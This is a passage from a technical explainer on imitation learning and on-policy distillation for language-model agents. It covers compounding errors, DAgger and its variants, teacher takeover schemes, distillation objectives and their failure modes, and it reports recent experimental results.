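That number would still rise with $T$ if $e$ stayed at 0.001. But a recording with twice as many steps contains twice as many labelled actions, so training on the same number of recordings can roughly halve the error per step, which keeps the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run about the same. The familiar argument that long outputs must fail because the chance of making no mistakes, $(1-e)^T$, shrinks towards zero depends on $e$ staying fixed as $T$ grows.

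The saving depends on the policy using the same parameters at every step. If the expert may follow an unrelated rule at each step, there is more to learn in a longer run, and $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. Rajaraman and colleagues studied a worst case of this kind, in which a run can earn a reward of up to $T$. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and $n$ recordings, behaviour cloning's shortfall grows as $|\mathcal S|T^2/n$. They proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert during its own runs.

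These results weaken the usual case for interactive training, which is that cloning leads to a performance loss of $T^2e$, while learning from the expert's labels in one's own states leads to a loss of only $Te$. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that this apparent gap disappears when the learner can represent the expert accurately. In the harshest environments, the loss from interactive methods also grows with $T^2$. Both results concern worst cases, so interaction can still help on particular tasks that fall between these extremes.

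Foster, Block and Misra also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With normalised rewards, the shortfall stayed flat as runs got longer on the robot and shrank slightly on the game. Their theorem guarantees that the yamllint agent will rarely open `linter.py` if it copies the expert well enough, but not that it will recover after opening the file.

### Continuous actions

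The theorem relies on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for tokens, but a robot's action may be a list of real numbers. A motor command that is off by 0.0001 still doesn't match. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example where $n$ noiseless examples bring the learner within about $1/n$ of the right action, but the probability of an exact match is zero. The earlier bounds are useless at an error rate of 100%, so we need to know whether small deviations grow.

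Errors can grow exponentially even in *stable* systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed stable systems with smooth, deterministic experts in which the error during execution over $T$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including offline RL, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds the same kind of noise in every state.

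The proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the learner's recordings. Each system has an expert whose actions stabilise it but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but both experts act, so a faithful imitator has to guess which system it is in. If it guesses wrong, its corrections amplify its errors. In a simulation of such a system, zero or random actions did worse than the imitators at first but better than all of them later.

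Two common robotics techniques help keep errors from compounding. One is to have the policy commit to a *chunk* of four or eight actions, which gives a stable system time to damp an error before the policy reacts to it. This reduced compounding in the simulation. The other is to record the expert across a wide enough spread of states, which lets ordinary cloning work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent the exponential growth. For unstable systems, no policy learned only from recordings can handle the worst cases.

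Foster, Block and Misra's walking robot has continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow exponentially. The exponential result therefore shows that such growth can happen, but does not reliably predict it for any given robot. The result does not apply to language models, because they choose from a finite vocabulary.

### Models that cannot represent the expert

For language models, the doubtful condition is the first, that the policy class contains the expert. A small student may be unable to reproduce everything a large teacher does. And if the expert fixed the yamllint bug after talking to a colleague, but the transcript omits that conversation, no policy that reads only the transcript, whatever its size, can fully account for what the expert did.

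Training with log loss can put a misspecified model's unavoidable errors where they do more harm. Suppose the expert allows exactly one right token at each step, and training must choose between two models. Model A is perfect on 999 of 1,000 prompts, but on the remaining prompt it gives the right token a probability of only 1% at every step. Model B gives the right token a probability of 99.6% at every step of every prompt.

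| | Log loss per token | Runs with a mistake, 100 steps | Runs with a mistake, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0046 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 0.0040 | 33% | 98% |

Log loss is lower for model B at every length, because it penalizes confident mistakes on a rare prompt more than slight inaccuracy everywhere. More data won't change which model has the lower loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this can happen even when every model in the class gives reasonable probability to every token. If the best available policy has squared Hellinger distance $m$ from the expert, log loss can select one at a distance of order $Tm$, up to the maximum possible distance. The error then depends on length again, because length multiplies the model's unavoidable error.

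The recordings contain enough information to avoid the factor of $T$. An estimator that compares policies by their likelihood over whole runs, and limits the influence of any single run, gets within a constant factor of the best policy. But it has to compare each candidate with every other, which is impractical for a neural network. Methods that add up a separate loss for each token can't avoid a factor of $T$ in the worst case, and the proof extends to some interactive methods that train one step at a time. Even for a simple class of linear models, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm comes close to a constant factor. The worst case for token-by-token losses uses an exponentially small $m$, so it isn't evidence that a typical student loses a factor of $T$.

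Misspecification is also a stronger argument for interactive training than the quadratic growth of errors. A misspecified learner can't fully match the expert, so it must make some mistakes and should make the least harmful ones. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learner needs to interact with its environment to find out which ones those are. Recordings of an expert who never opens the wrong file don't show whether opening it would add two steps or make the whole task fail.

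Viano and colleagues found that the training objective matters as well. Their algorithm, OVI, collects the expert's actions in the learner's states and compares them with the learner's actions using *value functions*, which estimate how much reward will follow each action. It adjusts the policy until no value function in a chosen class gives the expert's actions a much higher value than the learner's, so the learner doesn't have to copy every action. For example, if searching first and opening `config.py` first lead to the same result, a small model doesn't need to use capacity to predict which one the expert prefers.

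In simulated control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed both behaviour cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also proved that value functions can't provide this saving in data without interaction. A method that has only recordings and can represent only the expert's value function may need data in proportion to the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. A small learner may therefore gain less from visiting its own states if it must still copy everything the expert would do there.

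## Asking an expert to label the learner's own states

The most direct way to teach the yamllint agent what to do after opening the wrong file is to let it open one and then ask the expert for the next step. DAgger, short for *dataset aggregation*, is a training loop built on this idea. Ross and colleagues developed it for game-playing programs, with a person or a planning algorithm as the expert. For language-model agents, the expert is usually a larger model.

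### The DAgger loop

Round $i$ starts with the learner's current policy $\hat\pi_i$ and goes as follows:

1. Run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner does.
2. In every state that the mixture visits, record what the expert would do there, whichever of the two acted.
3. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
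4. Train a new policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole collection.
5. Reduce the expert's share $\beta$ and start the next round.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The first round normally has $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes it ordinary behaviour cloning. In the second round, the yamllint agent may open `linter.py`. The expert labels that state "search for 'ignore'", but if it is the agent's turn to act, the label only goes into the dataset and the agent may keep reading `linter.py`. The expert also labels each state that follows, so a single bad run can yield a series of corrections for states missing from the expert's own recordings.

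The expert keeps some control in early rounds because a learner with little data makes many mistakes that a later version won't, and labels for the states those mistakes lead to are mostly wasted. Ross and colleagues either shrank the expert's share of control geometrically or cut it to zero after the first round. The second option has no setting to tune, and they found that it often worked best.

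### The no-regret argument

Each new policy trains on states that its predecessors visited and then visits somewhat different ones, so it isn't obvious that repeated rounds will produce a good policy. Ross and colleagues addressed this with a result from *online learning*, in which a learner repeatedly picks a policy and observes its loss before picking again. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A *no-regret* method drives this difference to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary chooses each round's loss function.

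Their trick was to define the loss of round $i$ as disagreement with the expert in the states visited in round $i$. For simplicity, suppose that the learner acts alone. Then the loss of $\hat\pi_i$ in round $i$ is its error on *its own* states, which is the quantity that behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled. Over $N$ rounds, a no-regret method guarantees

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}\;+\;\gamma_N$$

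where $\gamma_N$ is the bound on regret and $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds together. The left side is an average over $N$ policies, so at least one of them does no worse than the average. For that policy, the recoverability bound becomes

$$C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C(\pi^*)+u\,T\,(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$$

Here $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

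The argument also explains why DAgger keeps its old data. Picking the policy that fits all the data so far is a no-regret method called *Follow-the-Leader*, but fitting only the latest round is not a no-regret method. For example, suppose a kart has a single fixed steering setting $w$, from 0 for full left to 1 for full right. If $w$ is below 0.5, the kart ends up at the left edge of the track, where the expert's label is 1. Otherwise it ends up at the right edge, where the label is 0. A learner that fits only the latest labels keeps alternating between 0 and 1, with a squared error of 1 every round. A learner that fits all the labels uses their average, so starting from 0 it goes to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on. Its steps shrink over time, and its squared error settles at 0.25.

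No fixed setting can do better than 0.25 on those labels. This illustrates the guarantee's main assumption, that some policy in the class can handle all the collected states. DAgger finds a policy about as good as the best one in the class, so $\varepsilon_N$ can be large if none can. It may well be larger than the error on the expert's recordings, since the collection includes states that earlier learners reached by making mistakes.

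The other assumptions are harder to meet with language models. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, such as regularised squared error for a linear model, and a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. It also needs the expert's average share to shrink towards zero. If the expert acts with probability $\beta$ at each step, the total difference between the mixture's state distribution and the learner's own is at most $2T\beta$. That difference can never exceed 2, so for runs of 100 steps the bound is informative only when $\beta$ is below 1%. The number of rounds should be roughly proportional to $uT$, but in practice people use far fewer. *CALM* (2026), a study of a robot arm that lifts oversized objects, used three rounds with expert shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

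### Driving and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues tested the loop on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and a linear controller learned to predict it from the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

Training on more expert laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and included no examples of getting back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. An earlier method that gradually blended in new policies still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

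In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planner with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no data on what to do when pressed against one. It often stayed there until time ran out. The player trained with DAgger got stuck in the same places, but the planner labeled those states, and the player learned to jump free.

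Giving the expert some control also helped in this game. When the planner's share of control was halved every round, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250, compared with 2,980 when the learner acted alone from the second round. The gap is small, but Ross and colleagues plausibly suggest that it arises because a stuck Mario produces hundreds of nearly identical states, and an occasional expert action frees him to reach new ones. Reducing the planner's share by only 10% per round slowed learning, and performance was still rising when the experiment ended.

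These learners were linear models that couldn't fit everything, so the choice of states was bound to affect them. A recent robotics experiment is more informative about neural networks because it gave both methods the same number of labels. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot to push objects aside until it could grasp a target, even though its arm often blocked the camera. With 26,373 labels, the student succeeded in 87.8% of simulated scenes when the labeled states included some from its own runs, and in 66.7% when they all came from the teacher's runs. The teacher was a trained network that saw every object's position in a simulator, so labels took little effort to produce.

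### Labels that include the cost of a mistake

DAgger weights every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. If the learner drives over the edge, the expert's only remaining action is to go straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner that minimises average disagreement could therefore learn to drive over the edge.

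Their alternative, AggreVaTe, replaces the expert's action with a price. The learner drives until a random time, tries some action, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. The total cost from that point on becomes the label for the action. The learner then trains to choose cheap actions. In the limit of many rounds, a random choice among the policies from all the rounds satisfies

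$$C(\bar\pi)\;\le\;C(\pi^*)+T\,\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost per decision that even the best policy in the class incurs, compared with taking the cheapest action, if the expert finishes the run. DAgger's bound charges every mistake the worst-case price $u$, while this one charges each mistake what it actually costs. The drawback is that the expert must finish an entire run to price one action.

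Scoring each action by how well the expert would do afterward can also mislead the learner. Suppose there is a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a long, safe one. If the expert can drive the narrow road, it scores better, so the learner takes it, even if no policy in its class can stay on it. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that the method can then fail although the learner could have managed the safe road. A similar problem would arise if a strong coding model could always recover from a risky edit but a small student model couldn't.

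### Mixing teacher and student turns

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents in May 2026. A random draw before each turn determines whether the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher labels every turn. The teacher was a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. Because the labels are text, the method also works with teachers whose token probabilities aren't available.

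In a second version, which borrows AggreVaTe's takeover but not its prices, the student acts for a random number of turns and the teacher finishes. The labels are still the teacher's actions, all with equal weight. On SWE-bench Verified, the students fixed these shares of the bugs:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
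| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These models are small, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing training methods. DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger one, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks that ran. Each score has a sampling error of around 2 points, so neither gap is decisive by itself, although DAgger came first at both sizes.

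The lead over SFT is bigger but harder to interpret, because SFT used only 684 runs while DAgger collected 512 in each of five rounds. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the 4B students at equal numbers of training samples. On a fixed set of 100 SWE-bench tasks, DAgger reached 26% with the largest number of samples, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

They also measured the reverse KL divergence from the teacher on histories the student had written. Under SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since further training on the teacher's recordings made the student less like the teacher in the student's own states. Wrong-file edits made up 23.8% of unsuccessful patches after SFT, 19.7% after turn-by-turn DAgger, and 15.7% when the teacher finished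 the runs.

In the turn-by-turn version, however, the student never had much control. The teacher wrote all of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second, and 60% in the remaining three. At 60%, the student writes all of the first three turns in only 6.4% of runs. The resulting states are very different from those of a student working alone, and the teacher's average share is far above the zero that the theorem requires. So the experiment supports training on histories that include some student mistakes, but it doesn't show that the training states must closely match those in deployment.

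The teacher's control partly compensates for weak students, whose early runs tend to fail before they reach anything worth labelling. After about 3,000 samples, the 4B student solved 20 of the 100 tasks with DAgger and 13 with on-policy distillation, where the student wrote every run by itself. *DTDD* (2026) adjusts the teacher's control automatically, having it take over when the two models' predictions diverge. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the teacher took over 90.2% of the time at first and almost never later on, except briefly when training became unstable.

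### Letting the expert finish

Lauffer and colleagues published a simpler scheme, called *on-policy expert corrections*, in December 2025. The student starts a coding task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over and finishes it. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. Because the expert finishes the task, the developers can test the final patch and keep only the runs that pass, which they couldn't do if the expert only suggested the next action.

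The student then trains on the expert's turns, with its own earlier turns as context. Compared with training on full expert demonstrations, this gave relative improvements of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student fixed 23 more of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified when trained on a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations than when trained on 2,000 demonstrations. The mixture also worked better than either kind of data alone, which makes sense if the student has to learn both how to start well and how to recover.

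The scheme lacks a no-regret guarantee. The team collected the corrections using a fixed student, so the student's turns became outdated as training changed the student. Once the expert takes over, the states also increasingly reflect the expert's choices. Handing over later helped only slightly. In a small comparison, the score was 31% after training with handovers in turns 0–6 and 32.6% after training with handovers in turns 16–30.

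More surprisingly, the 32B student's performance dropped sharply when Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned it on tasks it had solved by itself, using only runs that passed the tests and had no obvious loops. The 7B student gained little or nothing from the same training.

A related experiment suggests why. The 32B student scored 31.2% before this training, 40.0% after training only on the expert's turns, and 31.8% after training on whole corrected runs, which include the student's own turns before the handover. Training on its own turns therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of training on the expert's. Even when a run ends by passing its tests, SFT on the whole run also raises the probability of every useless file view along the way. For the 7B student, however, including its own turns made no difference.

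This result matters for the advice to "train on what the model actually does", because the student's histories were useful as inputs but its actions were poor targets. The result doesn't apply directly to RL, which also trains on the student's own actions but can lower the probability of actions from bad runs and collects new runs as the policy changes.

### The cost of labels

DAgger needs an expert action for every state visited. If a run lasts 40 turns, the 2,560 runs in Li and colleagues' five rounds require about 100,000 teacher turns, which a model can supply but a programmer can't. Robotics researchers have long tried to reduce this burden. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) lists several variants of DAgger that do so, including HG-DAgger, where a person watches and decides when to take over, and ThriftyDAgger, where a learned rule determines this. *TILDE* (2026) removes the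 person. When a monitor detects that a robot has failed at a task such as folding a dishcloth, a teacher policy takes over, and the system keeps the run if the recovery works.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, first released in July 2026, measures how long a language-model teacher needs to stay in control. The researchers first trained a student on full demonstrations. They then let it act, interrupted it at a random turn, and had the teacher continue for one turn, a few turns, or to the end. They looked for the shortest continuation that gave a clear gain over the initial student and a score at least comparable to that of the best student trained on full demonstrations alone. The next table compares that continuation length with the best demonstration-trained student.

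| Benchmark | Teacher turns | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) | Teacher cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 2 | 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (command-line tasks) | 3 | 5.4 points (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | To the end | 1.1 points (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

On ALFWorld, five teacher turns came within 1.8 points of full continuations and used 22% fewer teacher tokens, though the uncertainty is too large to rule out a real loss. A single turn was usually too short. On the command-line tasks, three turns scored 7.8 points higher than one and cost only 11% more. The teacher must read the student's whole history before its first turn, but later turns can reuse most of that computation at about a tenth of the normal input price.

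Long continuations can even lower accuracy. When the researchers had the teacher continue only failed runs on HotpotQA, dropping everything after its third turn removed 1.6% of the training text and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. They suspect that the longest continuations occur when the teacher is also struggling. Restricting help to failed runs cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, and with suitable truncation it barely reduced accuracy.

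Short continuations also compared well with on-policy distillation. A student trained on three-turn continuations solved 77.2% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar homes after 0.67 GPU-hours of training and data collection, while distillation peaked at 72.9% in a run of 9.9 GPU-hours. All of these results come from a single round of data collection. The best number of turns differed between tasks, and no theory predicts it.

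### Experts in unfamiliar states

DAgger's bound assumes that the expert is competent. If the expert can't recover from the learner's mistakes, $u$ is large and the expert's labels may be bad advice. Song and Zheng describe a warning sign of this problem in teachers that lose accuracy when they continue longer stretches of student text.

Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over after the student has written the entire answer can only get the student's score. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a teacher with 4 billion parameters solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems by itself and its student solved 73.8%, so taking over at the very end would lower the teacher's accuracy by 12 points. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's accuracy drops markedly as it takes over later in student solutions that end up wrong, which are also the solutions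 where a student most needs help.

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, argue that for agents the problem is smaller than it looks. They took the states from the fifth turn onwards where an untrained student differed most from its teacher, and had the teacher finish the run from each state eight times.

| Success rate | Student continues | Teacher takes over | Teacher from the start, on other tasks |
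|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% | 63.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 33.5% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 18.6% | 27.5% | 32.0% |

The teacher did better than the student from the same states in all three environments, so its actions there are still worth copying. But on WebShop, nine in ten of the teacher's takeovers failed, so Zhao and Yu go too far when they conclude that the student hasn't drifted beyond what the teacher can handle. The comparison with fresh starts is rough, since the tasks differ and a takeover leaves fewer turns, but it suggests that the student's history can greatly lower the teacher's success rate.

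Filtering by success, as in Lauffer and colleagues' scheme, removes many of the bad labels, but it also leaves the student with no training on states from which the expert can't recover. Another remedy is to improve the expert before it teaches the student. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses RL to train the expert to reach correct answers from text that the student has written.

Where neither is practical, it may be better to keep the teacher's histories. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) compared training on the teacher's histories with training on the student's, while the teacher supplied the targets. The teacher's histories produced better students when the gap between the models was large. On search tasks, where the teacher remained reliable after the student's turns, the student's histories worked just as well.

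## Distilling a teacher on text the student wrote

In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores what the student has written, and each update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Scoring takes much less compute than writing corrections, because a language model can compute its probabilities for every token of a finished transcript in a single pass, whereas it has to generate every word of a correction.

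### The objective at one token

The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, summed over the student's own answers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $s_t$ is the student's state at token $t$. Many implementations, including the one by Thinking Machines, estimate each term from the single token that the student sampled. The update multiplies the gradient of that token's log-probability by

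$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

so a token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it more probability than the student does. Developers can reuse their RL code and put $A_t$ where the reward would go.

Suppose the yamllint agent has `linter.py` open and its next move is a single token. The last two columns show how hard an average update pushes on each option's *logit*, the score the model converts into a probability.

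| | Student | Teacher | $A_t$ if sampled | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reading | 0.70 | 0.01 | −4.25 | −1.03 | −0.69 |
| Search | 0.29 | 0.50 | +0.54 | +0.96 | +0.21 |
| Open `config.py` | 0.01 | 0.49 | +3.89 | +0.07 | +0.48 |

After a reverse-KL step of size 0.1, the student's chance of reading on falls from 70% to 66% and its chance of searching rises from 29% to 33%. Its chance of opening `config.py` rises only from 1% to 1.05%, although the teacher gives that option almost as much probability as searching. Reverse KL scales the gradient for each option by the student's probability of choosing it, so an option the student almost never chooses barely changes. The forward-KL gradient for `config.py` is about seven times as large.

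The agent will usually sample "keep reading", which gets a negative weight. Song and Zheng explain that such an update raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the student's existing probabilities. Here that favors searching because it was already the agent's second choice, but the update would have favored another wrong file if that had been second.

Two papers from 2023 brought this kind of training to language models. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, lets the developer choose how much of the training text the student writes and which divergence to minimise. MiniLLM, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, minimises reverse KL over whole answers, so an early token's score also depends on how much the student and teacher disagree on later tokens. Thinking Machines score each token only on the disagreement at that token, and found that including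 later tokens didn't improve performance.

### Compute and scores

A pass-or-fail reward gives RL roughly the same amount of information however long the answer is, while the information in a teacher's scores grows with the number of tokens. To measure the difference, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then used the result as the teacher for the original model. Distillation reached the RL model's score in fewer than ten updates, whereas RL had needed 70. Distillation also worked on shorter answers, and Thinking Machines estimated that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. The experiment measures only the compute needed to copy a strategy that RL had already discovered.

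Their main experiment started from a student that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 updates. They extrapolated that SFT would have needed around two million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, distillation uses one ninth of the compute SFT would need if the teacher's answers already exist, and about one thirtieth if someone has to generate them for SFT. The initial SFT used more compute than the distillation that followed, so the result still depended heavily on off-policy data.

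The Qwen3 Technical Report had made a similar comparison. Starting from 55.0% on the same test, RL reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800.

An older version of a model can also serve as its teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

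In *self-distillation*, teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also includes the reference solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* and matched a common RL method while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. They could stop each answer at 1,024 tokens, compared with a limit of 16,384 for RL, because the teacher can score an unfinished answer.

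Several companies now use on-policy distillation to train models they release. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as examples, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4.

### A student that outperformed its damaged teacher

In May 2026, Nie tested whether a student could learn from a bad teacher without becoming as bad. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on one graphics card, with GSM8K as the target task. MMLU and TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions, measured whether the model kept its existing abilities. Nie deliberately damaged the teacher with five passes of SFT at a high learning rate. The student then wrote answers, the teacher briefly continued them, and Nie trained the student to reproduce the continuations.

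| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Mild SFT | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Harsh SFT (the damaged teacher) | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |
| Student of the mild SFT model | 0.512 | 0.290 | 0.434 |
| RL | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |

The student beat its damaged teacher on all three tests. Nie argues that the teacher could still suggest good next steps from the student's states, even though its own answers led it into bad states.

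The student scored between the base model and the damaged teacher on both retention tests, which could also be because training had moved it only part of the way towards the teacher. Nie didn't train a comparison student on text written by the damaged teacher, so the experiment can't show that the source of the states made the difference. On GSM8K, the student gained 1.8 points over the base model. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 questions and a sampling error of about 2 points per score. Mild SFT, which took all its states from a dataset, tied for the best GSM8K score and had the best MMLU score.

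The successful version also differs from the reverse-KL method because the student copied text the teacher wrote. When Nie had the student match only the teacher's next-token probabilities, its GSM8K score collapsed to 0.040. Next-token targets worked well for Thinking Machines, so something about Nie's set-up probably caused the collapse. Because the study used one small model and one target task, it is better evidence that a student can outperform its teacher than that on-policy states are the reason.

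### Why a stronger teacher may not help

Li and colleagues trained the same student, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model called R1-Distill-1.5B, with each of two teachers. The first was JustRL-1.5B, which several of the same researchers had made earlier by training R1-Distill-1.5B with RL. Training with this teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The second, R1-Distill-7B, is larger and slightly stronger than JustRL, but training with it produced no improvement. When they made JustRL the student and the 7B model its teacher, JustRL lost nearly everything it had gained from RL.

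*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven pairs of models. Teachers made from the student by RL closed 71% and 77% of the gap after 200 updates, while larger teachers closed between 13% and 47.5%. But closing a larger percentage of the gap doesn't always mean a larger gain. The teacher that closed 47.5%, a 4-billion-parameter mathematics model, raised its student's accuracy by 22.8 points, almost twice the largest gain from any teacher made from its own student. Teachers made from the student are also less useful in practice, because the developer already has a better model of the same size.

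One proposed explanation for why some teachers fail is that their scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the strongest of its teachers was the least effective, and attributes this to how poorly its scores separated the two. But Li and colleagues' 7B teacher failed even though it separated them well. It scored a correct student answer above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL.

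Coverage fits more of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability the student gave to the tokens that made up 90% of the teacher's probability. Students generally learned well when this was high, but when it was low they improved little or even moved further from the teacher, as we would expect from the agent's tiny probability for `config.py`. In Li and colleagues' successful run, training on only the tokens in both models' top 16 worked about as well as training on the student's whole top 16. So the method mostly shifts probability among options that teacher and student already share.

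Updates at different tokens also interfere with each other because they change the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues updated on a single token, its probability nearly always moved in the intended direction, but when they updated on full batches, this happened for only about half of the sampled tokens.

### Repetitive text with high scores

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The training loss fell smoothly, but by the end 99.4% of the student's answers hit the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers hit the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

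The teacher rarely starts a loop, but it can easily predict how one continues. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) points out that after thirty copies of a sentence, a thirty-first is the most likely continuation, so both the teacher and the student give it high probability and the corrective signal disappears. Averaging over tokens then gives looping answers a better score. Suppose the first 200 tokens of an answer have an average $A_t$ of −0.5, and the next 7,800 repeat themselves with an average $A_t$ of about zero. The average for the whole answer is about −0.0125, compared with −0.5 if it had stopped after 200 tokens.

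Cui and colleagues could see the problem before training began when they ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average score. The top tenth were unusually long and repetitive and almost never correct. With JustRL as the teacher, the top-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct. A teacher can assign high probability to each next token in an answer it would almost never write. Thinking Machines' reason for calling reverse KL "unhackable", that a low value always means the behaviour is likely under the teacher, therefore holds only one token at a time.

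Zhang and colleagues studied a related failure that starts with the end-of-text marker. In one batch, their student ended an answer with a marker to which the teacher assigned a very low probability, giving $A_t = -22.5$. That one token accounted for 32% of the measured influence on other tokens in the sample. Repeated updates of this kind teach the student not to stop, and its longer answers then reach states where the teacher is unreliable.

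### Long and mistaken prefixes

Li and colleagues also measured how quickly a teacher's help loses value as the student's text gets longer, by having the teacher, JustRL, continue long student answers from different points. After 1,000 student tokens, JustRL's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's own, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. In training, limiting answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, the later stages of training became unstable, and the instability started at the ends of answers and spread toward their beginnings.

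Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole answer when the student succeeds but only on its opening when the student fails. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes methods that have the teacher rewrite the student's answer or that mix the two models' tokens. These methods help the teacher by moving the states closer to those it would produce itself, but they lose some of the benefit of training on text the student wrote.

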